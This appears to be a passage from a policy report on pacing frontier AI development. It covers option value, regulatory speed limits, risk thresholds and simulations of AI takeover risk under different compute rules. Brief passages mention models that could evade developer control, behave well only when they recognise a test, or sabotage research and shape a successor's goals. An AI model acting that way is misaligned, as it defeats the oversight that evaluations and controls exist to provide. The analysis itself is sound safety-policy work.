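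The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If the hypothetical step carried a 1 percent risk, taking it now would be worth 0.188 trillion dollars. Waiting a year without learning anything or lowering the risk would be worth 0.069 trillion, so a developer that ignored the study would take the step now. With the study, waiting would be worth 0.76 trillion. A positive expected value is therefore not enough to justify an irreversible step, because deciding later may be worth more.

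Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion from a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they care only about the average result, so the argument for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

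Waiting is not always right. If B were 5 in the example, developing now would be worth 9 and waiting 8. Arrow and Fisher said that an irreversible action may be worth taking. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says companies should invest once the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. The result is also most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. If a developer can choose how much to do, and the benefits aren't proportional to the amount, learning can sometimes favour doing more at the start.

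According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires an opportunity to learn more, as well as irreversibility and uncertainty. A company that delays a model for six months and studies nothing loses that time and gains no option value. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that delay can mean missing an opportunity altogether. Offering a model through the company's own servers, for instance, is more reversible than releasing its weights.

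### Learning by waiting

How much we can learn by waiting depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of a forest whose owner can learn by waiting, because biologists can study the medicinal value of its plants while it stands. In their other example, an oil company has to drill to be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study a technology whose harms become known over time. Each sector of their economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will turn out to have seriously harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. Some sectors that have switched then can't switch back, so they continue to suffer the damage.

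As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. If disasters arrive at a rate λ, the probability μ that one is still to come falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to appear on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is 8.4 percent, and after 40 it is 3.3 percent. The least dangerous sectors should adopt the technology first, and the rest should follow at an increasing pace. In their example, where half the sectors could not switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years.

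They also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption. If the new technology's growth advantage is 1.8 percentage points a year instead of 0.6, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The damage grows with the technology's power, so getting stuck with it does more harm. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

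The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs and say the true values are hugely uncertain. They also mainly describe harms milder than extinction, such as disinformation or language models that damage learning in schools. Their more doubtful assumption is that people learn of the danger at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They assume this mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn about the danger.

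### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that assumption. In its two-period model, if a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nothing is learned if nobody uses it.

Let the technology bring a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d. A planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If people can abandon the technology after discovering harm, the planner should adopt it everywhere when

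b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of the trial period, and the third is the benefit of continuing if the technology proves safe. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the probability of harm was below 25 percent. Because using the technology provides information, the limit rises to 39 percent. A planner may therefore want to try the technology even when they expect a loss in the first period.

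If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing leads an optimistic planner to adopt less widely and a moderately pessimistic one to adopt more widely. With the same numbers and a 20 percent probability of harm, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt everywhere, while one who expects to learn should stop at 69 percent of the economy and see what happens. At a 27 percent probability, the first planner would adopt nowhere and the second should adopt in 45 percent of the economy.

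Gans's case for learning through use is strongest where the harm depends on how people respond. Laboratory tests can detect direct effects but may miss what happens once millions of people change their behaviour. He gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but has wider effects after its release. Testing before release could not establish what those effects would be.

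His argument is much weaker for catastrophes, and he is mostly concerned with other harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, society can observe the damage, stop, and do better in the next period. But if the first sign of danger is 10 million deaths, the lesson comes too late to prevent them. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for delay can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings information, because a planner who waits then never learns anything. He illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

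When someone claims that people can learn only by doing, Fisher and Hanemann ask whether that is true and how much doing it takes. Suppose the invented developer could release its model at one-hundredth of full scale, with one-hundredth of the gains and the harm. The expected loss from the trial would be about 8 billion dollars. If the trial revealed as much as the year of study, it would be well worth that loss. But if the chance of discovering danger is proportional to scale, as in Gans's model, the trial would have to reach 47 percent of full scale before its success brought the remaining risk below the break-even level. By then, it would have exposed the world to 0.94 trillion dollars of expected harm.

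AI developers are better placed than the oil company because they can build a model without releasing it. They must commit to training the model before they can study it, but they can then learn a good deal about it before release. How much they learn depends on which tests they run and how long they wait, so the length of a pause like Anthropic's experimental 14 days limits what they can learn from it.

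### A speed limit that follows the evidence

A company usually knows more about its own model than a regulator does, and it has less reason to care about harm the model could cause. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask which policy works best when both are true and people learn by waiting as well as by doing.

In their model, a company chooses in each period how far to develop or deploy a technology. It can hold that level or raise it, but never lower it. Every increase benefits society if the technology is good and harms society if it is bad, and nobody knows at the start which it is. The company gives gains at least as much weight, relative to losses, as society does. The invented developer fits this last assumption because it keeps a sixth of the gains and bears a hundredth of the loss.

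Information can arrive because the level rises or because time passes. The company sees everything the regulator sees and possibly more. Koh and Sanguanmoo place almost no other restriction on what the company learns. A later discovery may change the meaning of an earlier test, and a side effect may appear only after the technology has been in use for a while. The regulator can tax or forbid any path the company might take. It wants the policy that gives society the highest value in the worst case.

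The best policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the capability path it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and at each date it forbids the company to exceed that path. Below this cap, the company pays no tax and may do as it likes. The cap rises after good news and stays where it is after bad news.

For the hypothetical developer, the limit would allow no new step this year while the study runs, but would allow the step next year if the study had not flagged the model. Society's expected gain would be at least $0.55 trillion.

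Theorem 1 shows that, within the model, no other policy can guarantee more, whatever the company privately learns and however little it cares about harm to others. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can beat the path the regulator would have chosen itself, so the guarantee can't be higher than the value of that path. The harder part of the proof is showing that the guarantee is never lower than that value.

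Society's expected gain could be lower only if the company held back when society would have wanted it to continue. But the company is more eager to proceed than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the cap, it must have learned something bad enough to worry even a company that ignores most of the harm. The delay therefore benefits society too. If the company had a private test that caught half of the dangerous models the study missed, with no false alarms, it would abandon those models in its own interest, and society's expected gain would rise from 0.55 to 0.75 trillion.

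The cap does not prevent every bad decision. If the developer's private evidence put the risk of an unflagged model at 5 percent, it would go ahead because its own limit is 15.3 percent, although society would want it to stop. The regulator's figure of 0.45 percent already averages such cases with the more numerous safer ones, so the 0.55 trillion accounts for them.

A regulator that announced a fixed ten-year cap would want to abandon it as soon as strong evidence of safety came in, and a company that expected this might change its behaviour to influence the new rule. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where switching to another policy would be at least as good in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove in Theorem 2 that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy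 that gives the best guarantee. A government could therefore adopt it without binding itself to keep it. The theorem assumes that the regulator keeps trying to serve society, so it does not cover a regulator swayed by lobbying.

### The earlier result: a fee and a quota

In 2024, Koh and Sanguanmoo recommended a fixed fee and a hard cap, which they call a quota. After paying the fee, the company owes no further tax as it develops the technology up to the quota. In the basic version, the company learns only by developing the technology, the regulator learns nothing, and the fee counts as a benefit to society. The quota is the level that maximizes the sum of the company's and society's expected gains, based on what everyone believed at the start.

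The absence of any further tax matters because a tax that rises with development can lead a company to give up a safe technology to save money, and the regulator couldn't tell whether it had stopped for that reason or because of danger. The quota deals with what the 2024 paper calls weak optimism. When harms are rare and extreme, each month without a disaster makes a company somewhat more confident. The hypothetical developer would start to take the step once its estimate of the risk fell below 16.7 percent, while society would want it to wait until the estimate fell below 1.19 percent. Under an ordinary tax on each unit of development, a company can keep developing while its estimate is anywhere between those figures, and the paper shows that society's losses then have no limit.

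The speed limit keeps the hard cap but drops the fee. Its main addition is that the cap can rise over time as people learn, even if the company has not advanced. The 2024 paper had already found that a quota should change when the regulator learns. It also stressed that only the regulator's own beliefs should change the quota, which makes expertise inside government valuable.

### What the speed limit requires

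To enforce a limit, the regulator has to be able to observe capability. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) suggest measuring it by the amount of computation a company uses to train its models. That is fairly easy to check, but better methods can produce a stronger model from the same computation. A cap on released models would be even easier to enforce, but it would not cover the company's internal use of its models. Under either approach, capability could rise faster than the regulator intends.

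The analysis also assumes only two states, good and bad, and in the bad state every increase in capability does damage, including the first. This describes real AI systems poorly if they are useful up to some level of capability and disastrous above it, as they may be. The 2024 paper reports that its main results extend to more than two states, although its model includes only one kind of learning.

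Another limitation is that the policy Koh and Sanguanmoo call "robust" is robust to ignorance about the company, but the regulator still needs a starting probability of catastrophe and a value for the harm. If the initial risk in the invented example were 5 percent instead of 2, the developer should refuse the step even after a clean study, and the cap would never rise. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts of AI's worst risks differed by a factor of about 100, so two regulators could both follow the method correctly and set very different limits.

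### Whether early pauses teach anything

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives called on all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Acemoglu, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI*. The article also reports that no discernible pause followed, so we don't know what developers would have learned from one.

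Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the letter "seems premature". They write that more powerful models have not caused significant harm, and that people have learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers from continued scaling. They finished that version of their paper in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

The absence of harm is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 50 percent chance that each new generation of models carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that none carried any risk. After three generations without a catastrophe, they would still have put the chance of a 2 percent risk per generation at 48.5 percent.

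Their point about learning is better. Studying GPT-4 for six months could hardly have revealed the failures behind the July attack, because the models involved didn't exist yet. On the invented figures, even a study that catches 80 percent of dangerous models isn't worth a year's delay if the risk is below 0.28 percent. Anyone who thinks the risk of the next step in 2023 was lower than that can agree that a pause would have come too early. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent can reasonably disagree if they can name a study that would have worked.

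The letter also called on laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. That work might have reduced the risk directly, so judging the proposal only by what people would have learned misses a possible benefit.

### Dangers that give no warning

The case for learning as capability rises depends on weaker models revealing something about stronger ones, which may not happen for some dangers. A model that can't yet evade its developer's control gives little evidence of how a model that could evade it would behave. If a danger exists only above some level of capability, every model below that level looks equally safe whether or not the danger is real. The developer can increase capability slowly, see nothing wrong, and still face the same 2 percent risk on crossing that level. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper lists engineered pandemics and market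 crashes among the harms that occur all at once and on a large scale, where a record without disasters creates false confidence.

The theorems still hold in this case, because they cover the possibility that nobody learns anything. But the value they guarantee may be very small. Without the study, the best path for the invented developer's regulator is never to allow the step, and the guaranteed value is zero.

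The developer's best hope is then to test the dangerous model itself, after training it but before giving it access to anything it could damage. With a test that wrongly flags a tenth of safe models, waiting for the result is better than refusing the step only if the test catches more than about 52 percent of dangerous models. It might catch fewer than that if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well only because they are being tested.

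People who argue for waiting because dangers could appear without warning should also say when to stop waiting. If no weaker model could reveal the danger, studying weaker models for ten more years would not reveal it. They need to name other evidence that would persuade them to proceed, such as a proven method of containing the stronger model, or accept that they are arguing for a permanent halt.

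## Setting a limit on risk and a limit on delay

If the hypothetical developer announced a 1 percent cap on the chance of catastrophe, outsiders could not tell whether it had kept to the cap unless someone specified which harms count, over what period, who estimates the chance, and what the developer must do if the estimate is too high. A developer can also meet almost any cap by waiting long enough, but its customers and government will accept only so much delay. It therefore needs a limit on delay too, and the two limits can conflict.

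### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm a developer will accept. A capability threshold is a stated model ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the two and recommend using them together.

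A risk threshold addresses harm directly, so a developer can count deaths from cyberattacks and pandemics in the same unit and hold both to the same standard. A developer that sets capability thresholds by feel may accept far more danger from one source than from another without noticing. Fixing the risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

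The weakness of this approach is the risk estimate. AI has caused few serious accidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. Testing a model's abilities is also much more reliable than estimating the probability that those abilities lead to mass death.

Koessler and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose a risk threshold first and then build a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI system's capabilities to the harm. Developers use the risk model to estimate the capability level at which the risk would pass the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. They then base most decisions on the capability threshold, because they can test whether a system has reached it.

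Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1 percent chance per year that its model enables an engineered pandemic. It estimates that 20 groups a year would try to use the model for this and that one in 20 would get past the safeguards, so on average one group a year would get the model's help. The developer stays within its limit only if that help raises the group's chance of causing a pandemic by no more than 0.1 percentage points. If the safeguards stopped all but one group in 200, the limit would allow an increase of 1 percentage point. If 200 groups tried and the safeguards still let through one in 20, it would allow only 0.01 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and a real developer's would also be partly guesswork.

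Because the estimates are so weak, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax according to the risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust that estimate. That flexibility is sensible, but it also gives the company an excuse to keep a lax threshold. Asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, helps guard against this by making it harder for any one of them to steer the overall estimate. Crossing a risk threshold could also require the company to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the decision.

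### What other industries tolerate

Regulators of older industries have chosen numbers. Koessler and colleagues collected these examples:

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, United States | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
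| Transport of dangerous substances, United Kingdom | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The hypothetical developer's step looks tolerable by the nuclear standard for individual risk. A 2 percent chance of 10 million deaths among 8 billion people gives each person a 1 in 40,000 chance of dying, which lies between the two British limits. But the step looks intolerable by the limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Its chance of causing such an accident is 200 times the level that Britain rejects for transporting dangerous substances, and the accident would kill 10,000 times as many people. An AI developer that adopted only the individual standard could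 therefore justify risking millions of deaths.

Many regulators require risks between an upper and a lower limit to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Operators must keep reducing these risks until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This fixes a flaw in the simple cap, which requires no further reduction once risk is below the limit. For example, the hypothetical developer meets a 1 percent cap after waiting a year. If a second year would halve the risk again, waiting would forgo about $0.11 trillion in gains and prevent $0.5 trillion in expected harm, so the "reasonably practicable" rule would require the developer to keep waiting.

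The British and Swiss limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so copying another industry's limit does not settle how much risk AI developers should accept. Most regulators have still set their limits by copying other industries. Others looked at risks that people already accept, such as driving. Maritime regulators weighed benefits against deaths, using a ratio taken from aviation and measuring benefit by company revenue. Revenue would understate the value of AI if much of that value came from scientific discoveries that the developer could not charge for.

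A risk limit is also hard to interpret unless it specifies which dangers and what period it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer could appear strict by setting a low limit for each of many dangers, even if those limits added up to a high total. A yearly limit suits a company's planning, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

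The hardest choice is the baseline against which to measure risk. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count only the risk that the model adds. But if a company assumes that its competitors will soon release equally dangerous models, its own model seems to add almost no risk. Every company could reason this way, and all of them would then act recklessly.

When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, AI developers had no comparable numbers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with capability thresholds, but none stated an acceptable probability for a given harm. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model could do. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to say when severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define the limit by capability instead of probability. The article on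 codes of practice in the European Union's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but doesn't specify an acceptable level. The Act's numerical threshold for frontier models, 10^25 operations in training, measures computation and is used to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed requiring a company to keep the existential risk it poses below about 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. This is the last of the paper's four options, and the forecasting group considers it the best if a government can run it competently.

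The first option is a temporary pause. A company would use all its compute to serve outside customers, so it could not train a stronger model. The government could impose this almost immediately. Companies might still generate training data in advance, and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

The second option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research, compared with 50 percent in Gan's picture of a company at full speed. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then pay for it alone and share it with every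 competitor. But requiring too much publication could lead researchers to avoid working on the company's real models for fear of leaking its methods. The group would therefore start with a 5 percent minimum and raise it as the rules improved.

The third option lets companies use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier. This slows recursive self-improvement. It also postpones when a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should have little objection to this rule, since it has little effect if they are right.

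The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. The AI Futures Project supposes that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. Spreading that 40 percent over three companies and the 18 months of full-speed development gives 0.95 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched development to 30 months, each company would have to stay at 0.57 percent per month to keep the same total.

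A limit of 1 percent a month permits an 11 percent chance of catastrophe per company per year, or 30 percent for three companies together. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit. Per hour, it is nearly 14,000 times the chance of catastrophic failure permitted per flight-hour, and the event would be far worse than a plane crash. The invented developer could spread its 2 percent step over a year and use less than a fifth of the allowance, even though weighing everyone's gains and losses ruled that step out. The limit is this high because the group asked what one country could achieve under competition, and it is not an estimate of acceptable risk.

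Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened. The criterion "more than a billion people are dead" is clear, but by the time it was met nobody could intervene. "The chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre" is more useful but harder to get everyone to accept. The AI Futures Project would ideally set several limits, for outcomes ranging from lesser catastrophes to extinction.

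Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are easier to check, and they apply to everyone equally. Limiting risk through assessors' estimates is also untested. METR already assesses risks at several developers, but its report gives no probabilities.

### A risk ceiling and a delay limit together

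A risk ceiling caps the monthly chance of catastrophe that a developer may run at any time. A delay limit caps the number of months by which the developer may postpone any capability milestone. Suppose a developer with a monthly risk of 2 percent promises a risk of at most 1 percent and a delay of at most 18 months. Halving the risk takes 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed. If the research is half as productive, it takes 24 months, and the developer must break one of its promises. It can keep both only if research is at least 12/18, or two-thirds, as productive as assumed.

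Gan does this calculation for the whole climb from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top experts at almost everything. The stock of safety knowledge, S, multiplies both the state hazard and the step hazard by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves them. The final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without protection. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The unprotected hazard is therefore 57 times the ceiling, and the company needs

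S ≥ ln(57) ≈ 4.05,

which is 5.84 halvings.

At full speed, the developer puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research, and what it learns each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety research. Moving all compute into safety research multiplies that share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or 2.74. At that rate, halving the hazard takes 2.94 months, and 5.84 halvings take 17.2 months.

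Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the delay limit allows 12 more, so the company has 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed, even spending all 30 months on it would be too little, and no plan could meet both limits. A government could then accept either a longer delay or a risk above the ceiling.

A productivity of 0.57 isn't enough in practice either, because a company that did only safety research would never build the final model. Gan therefore works out a plan, called learn-then-replay, that includes both safety and capability research. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research while its stock of compute quadruples. It can then follow the original 18-month schedule, a year late, using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest still goes to safety research.

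During those 18 months the company learns 2.59 times as fast as usual. Over the whole period it does the equivalent of

12 × 2.74 + 18 × 2.59 = 79.5 months

of ordinary safety research, which adds 6.85 to S at the assumed productivity. It needs 4.74. This is one halving more than before, because the company is now also advancing, and in Gan's scenario the step hazard equals the state hazard. The plan therefore works if research is at least 4.74/6.85, or 0.69, times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has found a plan that works or shown that none exists.

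If research is as productive as assumed, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the chance under learn-then-replay rises to 8 percent.

Under the plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years, because compute grows so fast that most of that value comes near the end. Gan does not ask how a company would pay its bills during those 30 months, and a real company would probably need outside money.

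With better evidence about safety research, a company would have to give up much less to keep the promises. If it could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, it could learn for 7.5 months, then give 39 percent of its compute to customers, 40 percent to safety and 21 percent to capability. This would reduce services by 4.1 percent over five years, though by about half in the first two years, and would leave an 8 percent risk.

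### How a company meets the ceiling

A ceiling does not specify how to stay beneath it. In another of Gan's simulations, the company advances as usual until the hazard reaches the ceiling and then slows just enough to stay there. This strategy uses the same 12 months of delay as learn-then-replay, with the same ceiling and productivity, but leaves a 64.5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 2 percent. Keeping to the ceiling for 30 months guarantees only that the total risk stays below 77 percent. A limit on the cumulative hazard would control the total risk directly.

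Gan also compares versions of the AI Futures Project's options, each adjusted to delay a milestone by exactly one year. The table shows how many percentage points each version subtracts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Rule | Research as productive as assumed | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 58.6 | 15.3 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
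| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Ceiling, slowing only when necessary | 10.5 | −24.5 |
| Lag on models used for research | 6.8 | −12.1 |

A negative number means the rule makes catastrophe more likely. The ceiling and the lag mostly slow development near the end, when every extra month with a powerful model is dangerous. If research achieves little in those months, the company is worse off than if it had hurried. The minimum shares and the pause with safety research start building protection while the models are still fairly weak.

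### Pausing early or late

These results go against the AI Futures Project's own preference for a well-run risk limit over minimum compute shares. It prefers the risk limit because minimum shares gain most of their time while capability is low, and it would rather have that time later, when smarter models could help with safety research. Bostrom's case for building a model quickly and then pausing before launch rests on a similar expectation.

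Gan's formula shows what the disagreement depends on. Let A be the hazard still ahead, w the monthly hazard of standing still, and m the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes. If the company later resumes the same path, a short pause saves

m × A − w

of cumulative hazard for each month it lasts. At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Later, A shrinks because less danger lies ahead, while w grows because the current model is more dangerous. After month 15.9 the result is negative, and pausing does more harm than good.

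A late pause can still be better if researchers learn much more from stronger models and lessons from weak models soon become obsolete. Gan tested a 12-month pause that moves capability-research compute into safety. Under his basic assumptions, the best time to start is the very beginning, when the pause cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. That doesn't change if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If instead half of all safety knowledge is lost, the best time moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then has almost no benefit. It moves much later, to month 9.2, only when both are true. Pausing then cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

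The ceiling further restricts when a pause can begin, since a pause can't undo an earlier breach. Under a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month and those same two conditions, the company can keep both promises only if the pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it pauses earlier, it learns too little that still applies to the final models, and if it pauses later, it has already broken the ceiling. Under Gan's original ceiling, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

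In this model, an early pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. With a year's pause at the start, this effect alone lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but a year's pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. The gain could disappear if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

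### Where the safety compute comes from

A developer can also increase safety research without delaying capability by using compute that would otherwise serve customers. In his paper on compute allocation, Gan examines when this sacrifices less than taking the compute from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability level, but it delays better models and the point at which the company can switch its research chips to serving customers.

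In Gan's main scenario, the company should take compute for safety only from customers if they will get more than 63.5 percent of all compute once development is complete. Otherwise it should take some from capability research too. The answer also depends on how much compute research uses now. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the compute that research frees.

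If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, spending the extra safety compute mostly early cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting estimate is lower. This delays no milestones, so a company that fears losing its lead could do this much immediately. There appears to be room for the increase, since safety took only about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, according to figures Gan cites.

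### How much rests on judgment

The 75 percent, the 40 percent, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan added his own assumptions, including one about how compute is divided and another that three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the increase in capability. He says the results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates.

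Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. He reran the calculation with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the required productivities stayed at 0.57 and 0.69.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Gan tightened the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. Someone who expects a 5 percent risk faces the same difficulty only if they also insist on a ceiling 27 times stricter. Gan did not study the case where the ceiling stays at 0.0492, but the formula behind the 0.57 would then give about 0.1, and the two promises would be much easier to keep.

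Slowing the climb to 36 months lowers the required productivities slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but increases the services lost under learn-then-replay to 43 percent of the five-year total. Losing half of all safety knowledge on the way to the final model has a larger effect on the required productivity. Learn-then-replay then requires research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed, so it fails even if the assumption was right.

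There is little evidence for that assumption. Gan had no measurements, so the 8.3 percent came from assuming that a 12-month pause caused the fall from 75 to 40 percent and solving for the monthly rate that would produce it. Amodei believes safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones, which is encouraging, but he gives no rate.

Researchers could start by testing whether a safety method developed on one model still works on the next, since learn-then-replay depends on that. Records of near misses and small accidents, which Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting, would help show whether the danger is falling. Until such evidence exists, a developer that announces both a risk ceiling and a delay limit should say how productive it assumes safety research to be, and which limit it will give up if that assumption proves wrong.

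## Choosing the size of each step and the evidence for the next

To turn a risk ceiling and a delay limit into a training schedule, a developer has to choose a measure of capability and estimate the level at which a model would break the ceiling. It then works backwards from that level, allowing time to test each model and build safeguards. The result is a series of steps separated by checkpoints, which are planned points where the developer stops development until it has produced specified evidence.

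### Units of capability

Training compute, the number of calculations in a training run, is the easiest unit to check, but it misses gains from better methods, which can be large. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. A speed limit that held compute to its old rate of growth would therefore not have prevented the acceleration.

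Some developers correct for this by counting "effective compute". If better methods let a company reach the same ability with half the computation, each calculation counts double. But the company has to measure that saving by comparing models on tests, so its estimate of effective compute is only as accurate as the tests.

A benchmark index combines scores from many tests into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, by the company's own index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. An earlier estimate of 1.7 left out Anthropic's newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic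 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on real work.

The length of task a model can complete is easier to interpret. METR's "time horizon" is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. But a model that can do a four-hour programming task may fail at a four-hour laboratory task. Success half the time is also an odd standard for danger, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. Long tasks are also expensive to test, because someone has to measure how long they take a person.

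OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November 2026 and, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed them as a basis for shared safety standards. The table uses scores and abilities from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column is e^(−score), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

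| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI's models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 percent | Hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 percent | Reason usefully step by step |
| 0.76 | 47 percent | Produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Not yet known |

A developer can read this score while a model is still training, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a finished model. But the limit is hard to choose. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A developer could set a limit of 0.70, but could not base that number on any particular danger.

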